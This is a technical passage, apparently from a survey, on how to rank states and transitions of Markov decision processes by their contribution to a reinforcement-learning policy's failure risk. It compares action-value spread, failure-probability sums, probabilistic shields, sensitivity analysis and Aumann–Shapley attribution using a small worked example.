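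The most visited states don't necessarily form a good zone, because a run counts as staying inside only if all of its states are there. Suppose that 60% of runs go from the start through a hub to one of 60 different end states, and the other 40% go from the start through one passage to one end state. The three most visited states are the start, the hub and either the passage or its end, and no run stays within them. A zone made up of the start, the passage and its end would contain 40% of runs. Cohen and colleagues saw the same problem on a grid of 900 squares. With a limit of 60 squares, a method that favoured frequently visited squares chose a disconnected set that contained no complete run. Their own algorithm chose a set that contained some complete runs at that size, and one that contained over 80% of all runs with 250 squares.

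Finding the best safe zone is NP-hard, even when the Markov chain is known and runs last only two steps. The proof uses cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. If a walker moves at random through a network in which every point has d links, the probability of staying within a set of k points for two steps is at most ((k − 1)/d)², and it reaches this maximum only if the set is a clique. A fast method for finding the best safe zone would therefore also find cliques of k points, which is already known to be NP-hard.

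Their algorithm finds a zone nearly within a factor of 2 of the best on both criteria. It samples runs and ignores those that stay inside the current set. If a run contains m new states, the algorithm adds them all with probability 1/m, so it favours runs that add few states. It stops when the estimated escape probability is about twice the limit.

The set stays small because at most a fraction ρ of runs leave the best zone, where ρ is the limit. While more than 2ρ of runs still leave the current set, more than half of those runs stay entirely within the best zone. Each run that leaves the set adds its m new states with probability 1/m, so it adds one state on average. On average, then, at least half of the added states belong to the best zone, and the final set is at most twice the size of that zone. Repeating the procedure and keeping the smallest result gives nearly the same bound with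 99% probability.

### The measures side by side

The table below applies the state measures described so far to A, J and C, except those that give no definite value in so small an example. The policy picks left at J and slow at C. Fault localisation uses right and fast as the default actions, and backward responsibility treats random outcomes as choices. Measures that compare actions tend to rank J first, while those that follow failures tend to rank C first, so a tester should use at least one of each kind.

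| Measure | A | J | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value spread | 0 | 1 | 0 | How much can the choice here matter? |
| Best − second-best action | 0 | 1 | 0 | How much does the agent lose by just missing the best action? |
| Best − average action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | How much worse is a random action than the best one? |
| Variance of action values | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | How much does the choice reduce uncertainty about the outcome? |
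| Spread × closeness to the goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | Does the choice matter while the run is going well? |
| Fault localisation (Ochiai) | 0.59 | 1 | 0.67 | Do runs tend to succeed when the policy's decision is kept? |
| Causal effect, from the start | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | How much better is the policy's action than a random one? |
| Learned mask (α = 0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Does the agent need its own action here? |
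| True criticality (2 random actions) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | How much do two random actions in a row cost? |
| Safety margin (tolerance 0.1) | 1 | 0 | Unlimited | How many random actions can the agent afford? |
| Rank in importance-driven testing (first round) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Where should the tester query the policy first? |
| Boundary state | No | Yes | Yes | Is failure close but still avoidable? |
| Bug state | No | No | No | Could the policy do better from here? |
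| Risk | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | How likely is failure from here? |
| Visit frequency | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | How many runs come through here? |
| Importance, given failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | How many failing runs come through here? |
| Probability-raising cause (under this policy) | No | No | Yes | Does a visit make failure more likely? |
| Importance value | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | How much guaranteed safety depends on the choice here? |
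| Backward responsibility for the run A, C, F (pessimistic) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | How much power did this state have to prevent this failure? |
| Backward responsibility for the run A, C, F (optimistic) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Could this state have prevented this failure if the states off the run had helped? |
| In the best safe zone (limit 0.5) | Yes | Yes | No | Does this state belong to the policy's usual runs? |

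## Checking for risk that a state ranking leaves out

A state ranking can be mistaken for a list of the places where a policy is dangerous. In the five-state example, a tester who uses the action-value spread to find danger will look at J, although every failure happens at C. To check any ranking for this kind of error, a tester can divide the policy's total failure probability among the states, then see where the states with the largest shares fall in the ranking.

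### Splitting the failure probability

A run ends when it reaches F, so it can enter F at most once. The probability of failure is therefore equal to the expected number of entries into F per run. Each entry happens through exactly one transition, so one can count the entries separately for each transition and add them up:

Probability of failure = the sum, over all states s and actions a, of N(s) × π(a | s) × P(s, a, F)

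N(s) is the expected number of visits to s in a run. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s, which is 1 or 0 for the simple policies in the example. P(s, a, F) is the probability that taking a in s leads directly to failure.

The agent visits C in half of the runs, always picks "slow" there, and falls with probability 0.1, which contributes 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05. The only other transitions into F come from "right" at J and "fast" at C. The policy never picks these actions, so they contribute 0 and the total is 0.05, as before.

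N(s) counts visits, so it can exceed 1 in a model with loops. If slow left the agent at C half of the time, led to G with probability 0.45 and led to F with probability 0.05, each arrival at C would mean two visits on average. C's part would still be 0.5 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.05. In standard Markov chain theory, the expected visits are the entries of the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, where Q is the table of probabilities of moving between states that don't end the run. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses this matrix to study AI agents.

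This sum counts each failure once, because each has only one last transition. The importance score that Brázdil and colleagues use counts failures more than once. A and C both score 1, since every failing run visits both, whereas in the sum C contributes the whole 0.05 and A contributes nothing. The sum also weights a dangerous state by how often runs enter it, so a state that is always fatal but that only one run in a thousand enters contributes 0.001.

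The sum also misses some risk, because it attributes each failure only to the last step before it. If "right" at J led to a ledge from which the agent always fell, the sum would assign those failures to the ledge, although the mistake happened at J.

The action-value spread ignores how often the policy visits a state and which action it picks there, and the probability of failure affects the spread only through differences between actions. So J has a spread of 1 even though it contributes nothing to the failure probability, and C has a spread of 0 even though it contributes all of it.

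### A hazard that every action shares

The mismatch gets worse as a shared hazard grows. Suppose that a rock can fall on the agent at J with probability h, whichever action it picks. If no rock falls, the move goes as before. Each action then keeps only a fraction 1 − h of its old safety probability:

New Q(s, a) = (1 − h) × old Q(s, a)

New spread = (1 − h) × old spread

| h | Value of left | Value of right | Spread at J | J's part of the failure probability | Failure probability from A |
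|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

J's importance score falls as J becomes deadlier, and reaches 0 when nobody survives there. C's spread was 0 from the start, and would be 0 whether one crossing in ten was fatal or nine in ten.

Other scores that compare actions also shrink. The gap between the best action and the second-best, the gap between the best and the average, the causal effect and the importance value are all multiplied by 1 − h. The variance is multiplied by (1 − h)², so at h = 0.9 it drops from 0.25 to 0.0025. The Ochiai score from fault localisation falls from 1 to √(1 − h), which is 0.32 at h = 0.9, less than half of C's 0.67.

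The factor 1 − h is exact only if a run can't return to the state. For example, a state might have two actions: "go", which succeeds half the time, and "wait", which changes nothing. If the agent chooses "go" right after waiting, both actions are worth 0.5 and the spread is 0. But suppose a falling rock also has a 0.1 chance of ending the run at every step. Going is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, because the agent faces the rocks twice. The spread rises to 0.045, which is still much smaller than the failure probability of at least 0.55.

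These formulas follow directly from the definition of an action value. The observation behind them already appears in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), which considers using the gap between the best and average action values to guide a search for failures. The paper objects that when a collision is imminent, all the actions may have similar values because the choice hardly affects the outcome. It adds that a state with a large gap isn't necessarily dangerous. It proposes learning from people which states are critical, so that the score reflects the surroundings as well as the agent's own estimates.

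*The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example of the opposite error, which the "jump off the edge" action also caused at C. In the example, an empty, straight road counts as critical because a sudden turn of the wheel could send the car into a wall. The failure sum avoids this error because each of its terms has the factor π(a | s), which is 0 for any action the policy never takes.

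Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a formal treatment. Two of them, Pranger and Könighofer, also worked on importance-driven testing. They want to explain the decisions of a shield, which is a program that blocks an agent's action if it is too risky. They define the risk of an action as the probability of failure if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. Given a limit on this risk, they sort states into four categories:

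- **Safe:** every action is within the limit.
- **Critical:** some actions are within the limit and others exceed it.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds the limit, but nothing has gone wrong yet.
- **Unsafe:** the failure has already happened.

With a limit of 0.05, J is critical, C is dangerous, F is unsafe, and A and G are safe. If rocks start falling at J, J becomes dangerous as soon as h exceeds 0.05, when its spread is still about 0.95. The categories therefore reflect the kind of hazard that the spread leaves out.

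Rieder and colleagues present the categories as a decision tree that sorts the states. In a driving task with three lanes and variable speed, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, while the tree had 57 nodes. A user who wants to know why the shield blocked an action gets a second tree, which adds the most probable paths from that action to failure until their combined probability exceeds the limit. On a slippery grid with a limit of 0.075, the paths shown for the blocked move north had a combined probability of 0.08. The user can therefore see the transitions that create the danger as well as the state where it begins. Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the explanations but have not yet tested whether people understand them.

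The categories are a good first check, but they don't account for how often a policy visits a state. C would be classed as dangerous whether half of all runs crossed it or one in a million did. The categories also depend heavily on the limit. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 would reclassify C as safe.

### Averages and rare losses

A ranking can also miss a decision that matters, because action values are averages. Suppose that crossing C can damage a robot. Slow always causes 1 unit of damage. Fast usually causes none, but has a 10% chance of causing 10 units. Both actions have an expected damage of 1, so every score based on expected damage puts C at 0. But the choice would matter a great deal to someone who can't tolerate more than 5 units of damage, since only fast can exceed that limit.

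The information disappears when the cost or reward of each transition goes into an average for the state and action:

r′(s, a) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s, a, s′) × r(s, a, s′)

This simplification is common because it leaves the expected total reward unchanged. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, show that it can still change other features of the total reward's distribution. Value-at-risk, a measure from finance, concerns the probability that a total falls below a threshold.

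Their example is a warehouse with room for two items. When it is empty, ordering two costs 8, and each sale brings in 8. Customers buy zero, one or two items with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the net reward is −8, 0 or 8. The simplified version replaces these rewards with their average, 0. The same policy maximises expected reward in both versions. But if the aim is to earn more than 7.5 over two periods, the best probability of success is 0.6875 with the original rewards and only 0.25 with the averaged ones. Averaging removed good outcomes as well as bad ones, and here it greatly understated the chance of reaching the target.

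This problem matters when people rank states by expected reward or cost, or when some failures are much worse than others. For example, a drone that scrapes a wall and one that falls into a crowd have both violated a rule against collisions, and representing both with a single failure state would hide the difference in harm. The problem doesn't affect safety probabilities, because a run either fails or doesn't, and the probability of failure describes that whole distribution.

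### Small risks over many steps

Small risks at each step can add up to a large risk over a long run. In the corridor described earlier, each careless step carried only a 1% risk, but an agent that took all 100 failed 63% of the time. If every action carried that same 1% risk, the agent would fail just as often, but the spread would be 0 in every state.

Splitting the failure probability doesn't identify one main source of failure here either. The first state contributes 0.01, and the last, which only 37% of runs reach, contributes 0.0037. The ten largest parts account for less than a sixth of all failures, so it is better to keep adding parts until they cover most of the failure probability than to stop at a fixed number. Covering 90% of the failures in the corridor takes 85 of the 100 states.

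Safety rules that judge each action separately also fail when risks accumulate. Heck and colleagues studied shields that allow an action if it doesn't raise the lowest achievable risk by more than some factor. One of their examples has three states in a row. In the first and second, the agent can choose between a cautious action, which always succeeds, and a risky one, which fails with probability 0.1. In the third, every run has a 0.1 chance of failure. The lowest possible failure probability is therefore 0.1. Taking one risky action raises the failure probability to 0.19, and taking both raises it to 0.271.

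Suppose the limit for the whole run is 0.2, and the shield allows any action that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk. The shield allows both risky actions because, judged separately, each raises the risk only from 0.1 to 0.19. The policy then exceeds the limit. Under the definitions of Rieder and colleagues, all three states would be safe at a limit of 0.2, because no single action has a risk above 0.19. Their categories can therefore miss the danger of taking both risks.

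Heck and colleagues prove that, for any such factor and any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the shield allows a series of choices that no safe policy would make.

A shield can do better if it remembers what the agent has already risked. One version, which Heck and colleagues call optimistic, keeps a running total:

Extra risk = the sum, over the steps so far, of the probability of getting to that step × (the risk of the chosen action − the lowest possible risk there)

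In the example, the agent is allowed 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of additional risk. The first risky action uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, because the agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving the first. The total of 0.171 would exceed 0.1, so the shield blocks the second action. Like the failure sum, this calculation weights each danger by how likely the agent is to meet it.

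But memory isn't enough when runs can branch. In another of their examples, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. A policy may therefore pick the fatal action in either state, but not in both. A shield has access only to the current run, so it can't determine what the policy would have done in the other state. If it allows the fatal action in both states, some policies will always fail. If it blocks the action in one of them, it will interfere with a policy that was within the limit.

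From this, Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield can both keep every policy safe and leave every safe policy alone. This holds even for shields that use the whole history of the run. When the limit is 0, so that no risk is acceptable, simply blocking actions state by state achieves both aims.

The theorem is about shields, but the example also applies to rankings. Whether the fatal action in one state is acceptable depends on what the policy does in the other, so no score computed for each state separately can determine this. The tester has to calculate the failure probability of the whole policy.

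### The same state under two policies

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argued in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that safety is a property of policies, not of states or actions. They considered robots that explore unfamiliar terrain, and counted a policy as safe if the robot could get home with a given probability whenever someone recalled it.

One example is a small MDP with three actions, a, b and c. A policy that takes a twice and then alternates between b and a is safe at a level of 0.8. A policy that takes a once and then repeats c always ends in a state it can't leave. Both policies take a in the start state and pass through the same state afterwards. Neither that first action nor that state can be labelled safe or unsafe, because safety also depends on how many times the agent visits a state.

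The slippery passage also illustrates this. Suppose an agent that has crossed C can turn round and cross it again, and each crossing fails with probability 0.1. An agent that sets out to cross seven times fails with probability 1 − 0.9^7, or about 0.52, and one that never stops crossing is certain to fail. The state, the action and the probability of the transition to F are the same each time, but the expected number of visits depends on the policy. For the agent that never stops, this number is 10 per arrival at C, so the failure sum handles the counterexample correctly, giving 10 × 0.1 = 1.

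Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026) show this dependence on the policy in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*. They score a state by the share of runs to a target that visit it, much as Brázdil and colleagues do, but they also calculate the lowest and highest scores it could get under any policy able to reach the target. In the five-state example, with F as the target, C's score ranges from 1/11, if the policy goes right at J, to 1, if it goes left. J's score ranges from 0 to 10/11. With ranges this wide, we can tell little from the model alone about where failures will come from.

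Kobialka and colleagues also score whole paths from the start. The importance of a path is the share of runs to the target that begin with it. Two paths into the same state can get different scores, which a list of states can't show, so a tester could see that most failures at a junction follow one particular path into it. They leave scoring sections from the middle of a run for future work.

The ranges can take a long time to calculate. In a model built from the records of a bank's loan applications, 66 of 258 calculations over all policies hit a one-hour time limit. Considering only the policies most likely to reach the target cut the average time to 0.02 seconds. That shortcut makes sense when the target is a loan, which applicants want to get, but if the target is a failure, it selects the policies that fail most often. In the example, it would keep only a policy that goes right at J,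 and C's score would be 1/11.

Moldovan and Abbeel also warn against judging safety from an average of several possible models. For example, a robot might face a door that either opens at the first push or never opens, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push works half of the time, so ten pushes appear to open the door with probability 0.999, when the true probability is 0.5. A failure sum has the same problem if its transition probabilities come from sparse data, so repeating the calculation for each plausible model is worthwhile.

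Defining safety for whole policies makes the search for a good policy harder. In Moldovan and Abbeel's setting, even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that is quicker to check but can rule out some safe policies. A tester who already has a policy and a known model avoids this difficulty and only has to solve one set of linear equations to compute the failure sum.

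### What a better state score could fix

State rankings were arguably designed for purposes other than measuring danger. Pouget and colleagues offer theirs to help people understand a policy, and Huang and colleagues look for states where a random choice would lead to a much worse result. For these purposes, 0 is the right score for C. It also makes sense for J's score to drop as more rocks fall, because a good choice then saves fewer runs.

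This handles shared hazards well, as long as nobody takes a low rank to mean a low risk, but it doesn't solve the problem of averages. When slow has a penalty of 1 and fast has a 10% chance of a penalty of 10, there is a decision to make at C, and the ranking doesn't show it.

A second reply is that rankings computed from a model already take transitions into account. This is true of the estimates that Pranger and colleagues use, which weight the value of each next state by its transition probability. The information about shared hazards is lost only when one action's value is subtracted from another's. Listing the risk of the policy's own action next to the spread would restore it. If the chance of a falling rock at J were 0.9, J would have a spread of 0.1 and a risk of 0.9, so the danger would be easy to see. Computing these risks takes little extra work when a model is available.

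Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary value iteration approaches the lowest achievable failure probability from below. Stopping it early therefore makes a state look safer than it is. They instead use newer variants of the method that give an upper bound.

A state's part of the failure sum is also a score for the state, and it rises with a shared hazard. So the rock example is an argument against ranking states only by differences between actions, not against state scores in general. But a single number per state can't show which outcome the risk comes from. Suppose the 0.1 chance of failure at C consists of a 0.09 chance of slipping and a 0.01 chance of being hit by a rock. C's part is 0.05, of which better boots would address 0.045 and a helmet only 0.005. To see this, one has to give the two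 accidents separate end states and look at the transitions.

### Turning transitions into states

One could also keep the state ranking and change the states. In *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping*, Ma and Yu (2019) turn each transition into a state of a larger model, so that rewards belong to states instead of transitions. Each new state records the old state, the action, the next state and the reward. Ma and Yu prove that the sequence of rewards keeps exactly the same probabilities, so measures such as variance and value-at-risk are unchanged.

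The transformation can enlarge a model with |S| states, |A| actions and |J| possible rewards to |S|² × |A| × |J| states. The five-state example, with five different actions and two possible rewards, could need 250 states, although only eight transitions can happen. The full bridge-maintenance model that Gross checked had about 330 times as many transitions as states, while the Markov chain that the policy produced had only about eight times as many. Fixing the policy first and then enlarging the chain therefore takes much less computation. The transformation also removes a property that some methods require, namely that the process keeps returning to its states.

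However, enlarging the model doesn't fix the action-value spread. After the transition from A to C, the agent has the same actions with the same values as at C in the original model, so the spread is still 0. After the transition from C to F, the agent has no choices left, so the spread is also 0. Both results follow from how Ma and Yu define the new states. Visit frequency does become more useful in the larger model, because the expected number of visits to the new state "C, slow, F" is 0.05, which equals that transition's part of the failure sum.

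Ma and Yu reduce the size of the larger model by merging states that have the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to every other state. This leaves the sequence of rewards unchanged, but it can combine transitions that a tester needs to tell apart. If the policy sometimes went right at J, then "J, right, F" and "C, slow, F" would be separate states in the larger model. Both end the run, so if they also had the same reward, this method could merge them. The variance would still be correct, but the tester could no longer distinguish a bad decision at J from a slip at C.

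### Adding a risk allowance to the state

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a safety level to each state, which is the highest probability of failure the agent is still allowed from there. Whenever the agent acts, it also chooses a level for each possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, can't exceed the current level, and each level must be at least the lowest failure probability achievable from its state.

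In the five-state example, if the probability of failure from A is limited to 0.05, the levels for J and C can average at most 0.05. C's level is at least 0.1, so J's must be 0, and the agent must go left at J. With a limit of 0.1, J's level could rise to 0.1, which would let the agent go right at J with probability 0.1. The probability of failure from A would then be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, which meets the limit.

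Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that follows these rules, and chooses actions based only on the current state and level, stays within the limit both during and after training. The best policy the method allows can come as close as desired to the best safe policy. This is compatible with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because the agent has to divide up its allowance before the run branches. In the example with two fatal actions and a limit of 0.5, the two levels can average at most 0.5, so the agent can be free to pick the fatal action in one state only if it gives up that option in the other.

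The method needs a finite model whose safety-relevant transition probabilities are known. It also turns each state into infinitely many, since the risk allowance can be any number between the lowest achievable risk and 1. A ranking would then have to treat J with an allowance of 0 and J with an allowance of 0.1 separately. The added complexity is worthwhile for training an agent that must stay within a risk limit. For judging a finished policy, it is simpler to leave the states as they are, calculate the failure sum, and read it alongside the ranking.

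## Ranking transitions

The failure sum is already a score for transitions. In the five-state example, it assigns the whole failure probability of 0.05 to the transition from C to F and 0 to every other transition, even the one from A to C, which puts the agent on the slippery passage. The sum also can't show which probability would do the most harm if it were wrong in the model, or why failures became more common after several things changed at once. Other measures of transition importance can, although researchers developed most of them for other purposes.

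### Value change

A simple way to score a transition is to compare the value of the state where the agent lands with the value one would have expected just before chance acted:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − the sum, over all next states s″, of P(s, a, s″) × V(s″)

An agent that goes slow at C has a safety probability of 0.9. If it falls, the value drops to 0, so C to F scores −0.9. If it gets across, the value rises to 1, so C to G scores +0.1. A to C scores 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, and A to J scores +0.05. J to G scores 0 because going left at J always leads to G.

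*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) interprets this score by treating chance as a second agent, "nature", which picks the next state after the first agent picks an action. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state. B is nature's advantage. The paper calls the agent's advantages skill and nature's advantages luck. In its example, two people each buy a lottery ticket and only one wins. Neither chose better numbers, so the difference in outcome is luck.

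They prove that skill and luck together account for the whole result of any run. If later rewards count as much as early ones, then

result of the run = V(start) + the sum of the agent's advantages + the sum of nature's advantages

A safe run counts as 1 and a failed run as 0. In the failing run from A through C to F, the agent follows its usual policy, so its own advantages are all 0. The remaining terms sum to 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.9 = 0, which matches the value of a failed run. For the run from A through C to G, the sum is 0.95 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 1, which matches the value of a safe run.

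A deterministic policy always has a skill of 0 when measured with its own values, which can hide a systematic mistake. If the policy always went right at J, V(J) would be 0 and V(A) would be 0.45. Landing in J would score −0.45 and going right would score 0, so a failure caused by a bad decision would be attributed entirely to luck. The equation holds for runs from any policy, so a tester can take the values from a better policy. With the values of the safest policy, landing in J scores +0.05 and going right scores −1.

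The scores of the transitions that can follow an action average to 0 when weighted by probability, so they can't be averaged into a ranking over many runs, but their squares can. For a deterministic policy judged by its own values, the variance of the outcome is the sum of each transition's squared score times the expected number of times a run makes that transition. In the example, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. C to F accounts for 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.0405 of it, or about 85%, while A to C accounts for less than 3%.

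Pan and Schölkopf wanted to make agents learn faster, not to explain failures. Their method estimates values, skill and luck together from recorded runs. The luck terms have to average 0 over the possible next states, which is hard to enforce without knowing the transition probabilities, so they trained a separate network to approximate those. They tested the method on five simplified Atari games, training each agent for 10 million frames. In the games without randomness, leaving out the luck terms made no difference. In the others, agents that accounted for both skill and luck scored highest, followed by those that accounted only for skill, then those that accounted for neither. So luck can be estimated well enough to be useful even without a ready-made model. The experiments didn't test whether people can use these estimates to find hazards.

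### Sensitivity

Value change takes the model's probabilities as given. Sensitivity measures how fast the failure probability would rise if they shifted. Suppose that after action a in state s, a small probability e moves from next state x to next state y. Then

rise in failure probability = N(s, a) × (V(x) − V(y)) × e

where N(s, a) is the expected number of times per run that the agent takes a in s. This is exact if a run can't return to s. Otherwise it is an approximation that improves as e gets smaller, because the shift also changes how often the agent comes back.

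| Probability moves from | to | Expected visits | Value difference | Rise in failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to J | A to C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1e |
| C to G | C to F | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5e |
| J to G | J to F | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5e |

If the true chance of falling at C were 0.11 instead of 0.1, the policy would fail with probability 0.055. An error of the same size at A would raise the failure probability only to 0.051.

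The last row describes a slip that can't happen in the model, where going left at J leads to G with probability 1. The slip therefore contributes nothing to the failure sum. But if the real agent sometimes slipped into F while going left, each percentage point of slip probability would do as much harm as one at C. A tester who worries that the model is wrong should check J as carefully as C, even though J looks safe in the model.

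Someone who knows the machine has to decide which slips are plausible enough to include. A direct slip from A to F, taking probability from the transition to J, would have a sensitivity of 1, higher than anything in the table. If every conceivable slip counted, the start state would rank first or close to it in almost any model.

In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute sensitivities for models in which many transitions can share one parameter, such as the chance of slipping on a certain type of ground. They first solve one set of linear equations for the values, then another set for each parameter. This is slow if there are thousands of parameters, so they also develop a linear program that finds the parameters with the highest sensitivities without computing the sensitivity of every parameter.

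On a grid world with 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters, computing the values took about 15 minutes. Computing every sensitivity would have taken about ten more hours, whereas finding the top ten and their sensitivities took 27 minutes. For an ordinary Markov chain with a fixed start, the formula above suggests a simpler approach. Solving one set of equations gives all the values, and solving another gives all the expected visits. Each sensitivity then takes only a few multiplications.

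A high sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that a probability needs more data. In one of Badings and colleagues' examples, a vehicle delivers a package across five types of terrain, and rough estimates of the slipping probabilities give an expected trip of 25.51 steps, when the true figure is 21.62. The trip length is most sensitive to the fourth terrain type, with a derivative of 22.96 against 16.00 for the first. But the estimate for the fourth type already rests on 60 samples, and the one for the first on only 12.

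Badings and colleagues therefore put an interval around each probability, computed the longest expected trip that these intervals allow, and measured how much one more sample would shorten it. The reduction was 2.74 steps for the first terrain type and 0.07 for the fourth. The third type scored 0 on both measures because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

They also tested this idea as a way of collecting data, on a grid with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters. Sampling where the calculated improvement was largest approached the true result faster than sampling evenly or wherever the interval was widest. It also beat a strategy that multiplied the interval's width by the expected number of visits. That strategy leaves out the difference in value between the outcomes, so its weaker result is good evidence that this difference matters. However, the calculation is much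 harder with intervals, and it exceeded the one-hour time limit on a grid of 80,000 states.

The method assumes that no transition appears or disappears as the parameters vary, so a tester would have to give the slip at J a small positive probability before the method could include it.

Larger models may need sampling. In *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026) estimate sensitivities from simulated runs, without building the whole model or solving any equations. For each transition in a run, they divide the derivative of its probability by the probability itself. They sum these ratios over the run and multiply the sum by the run's result. The average of these products over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the sensitivity, provided that runs always end and some regularity conditions hold.

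For the fall at C, counting a failure as 1, each failing run contributes 1/0.1 = 10 and every other run contributes 0. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is 50 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.5, the correct value. With 1,000 runs, the estimate is typically off by about 0.07. Gall and colleagues report that the method handles models far too large for linear solvers and models with continuous states.

Sampling, however, is a poor way to study rare slips. If the slip at J has probability 0, no run contains it, and the estimate is 0 instead of 0.5. Gall and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the derivative to be 0 wherever the probability is 0. Giving the slip a probability of 0.001 would satisfy this condition, but only one run in 2,000 would include it, and that run would add 1,000 to the total. The estimate would therefore vary widely unless the tester simulated a very large number of runs.

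### Attributing a change in risk

Each sensitivity describes the effect of a small change to one probability. Suppose icy weather raises the probability of going from A to C from 0.5 to 0.8 and the probability of falling at C from 0.1 to 0.2. The failure probability then rises by 0.11, from 0.05 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The sensitivities predict a rise of only 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08. They leave out the remaining 0.03 because it comes from the two changes combined, with more runs crossing a more slippery passage.

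Analysts often test several changes at once by trying a grid of values, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) remarks that a grid analysis of eight parameters at once is probably never done in practice. It uses algebra to find the exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable values. In a small medical model, a conventional analysis could place the limit of cost-effectiveness only somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, while the exact method put it very close to 0.7. The method helps analysts decide which combinations are tolerable, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed to a rise that has already happened.

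Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models*, divide it with the Aumann–Shapley value, a relative of the Shapley value for quantities that change gradually. All the probabilities move in a straight line from their old values to their new ones. At each point on the way, one notes how sensitive the result is to each probability. Then

share of a probability = (its new value − its old value) × its average sensitivity along the way

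In the example, the failure probability is the probability of reaching C times the probability of falling there, so its sensitivity to each factor equals the other factor. The probability of reaching C rises by 0.3, and the probability of falling averages 0.15 as it rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the transition from A to C gets a share of 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. The probability of reaching C averages 0.65, so the transition from C to F gets 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. The two shares add up to 0.11, the total increase in the failure probability.

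The Shapley–Shubik value instead changes each probability in a single jump, one after another, and averages the effects over all possible orders. The transition from A to C adds 0.03 if it changes first and 0.06 if it changes second, which again averages 0.045. The two methods can disagree slightly in more complicated models. Baier and colleagues use the example of a Markov chain that simulates a die by tossing three coins. When two of the coins become biased, the probability of rolling a one falls by about 0.0595, from 1/6 to 3/28. The Aumann–Shapley value assigns +0.0583 to one of these coins and −0.1178 to the other, while the Shapley–Shubik value assigns +0.0595 and −0.1190. Both assign 0 to the coin that didn't change.

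Baier and colleagues suggest choosing whichever version is closer to how the changes happen. For example, temperature and humidity might drift together, whereas an engineer usually replaces parts one at a time. The Shapley–Shubik value also takes far more computation when there are many parameters, because each added parameter doubles the number of combinations.

The method can also separate a change in the policy from changes in the environment. Suppose in the same icy weather a new version of the policy goes right at J on a tenth of its visits. The failure probability then rises to 0.18, 0.13 more than at the start. The shares of this increase are 0.065 for the fall at C, 0.035 for the new policy and 0.03 for A to C. The share for A to C is smaller than before because avoiding J now has a small benefit. A team that saw only the total might blame the new policy for the whole increase.

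We can apply the method to an existing risk instead of a change, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. If we compare the original example with an imaginary one where nobody falls at C, the method assigns the whole 0.05 to the fall. If we compare it with one where nobody goes to C either, the method assigns 0.025 each to the fall and the transition from A to C. Neither comparison is wrong, so a report should state which one it uses.

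Baier and colleagues' main result is a proof that a computer can always decide whether a share is at least as large as a given fraction. This isn't obvious, because the averages can involve logarithms, which have no exact decimal form. They report no experiments and expect approximations to be good enough in practice. Approximating also avoids writing out the failure probability as a formula, which can have 2^k terms for a model with k parameters, even if the model has only k + 3 states. A tester can instead compute the sensitivities at, say, 20 points between the old and new values and average them.

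### Splitting the effect of one action

After a failure, people often ask whether a different action would have prevented it, and if so, how. A different action can help by changing what happens next in the environment, or by leading people and machines to act differently later on. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate these two effects in four steps:

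1. Take a run that has already happened and pick an alternative to one of its actions.
2. Estimate the expected outcome if the agent had taken the alternative. The total effect is this estimate minus the actual outcome.
3. Estimate the outcome if the original action had stayed in place but everyone had later acted as they would have after the alternative. The difference from the actual outcome is the part that passes through later actions.
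4. Assign the rest of the total effect to state transitions.

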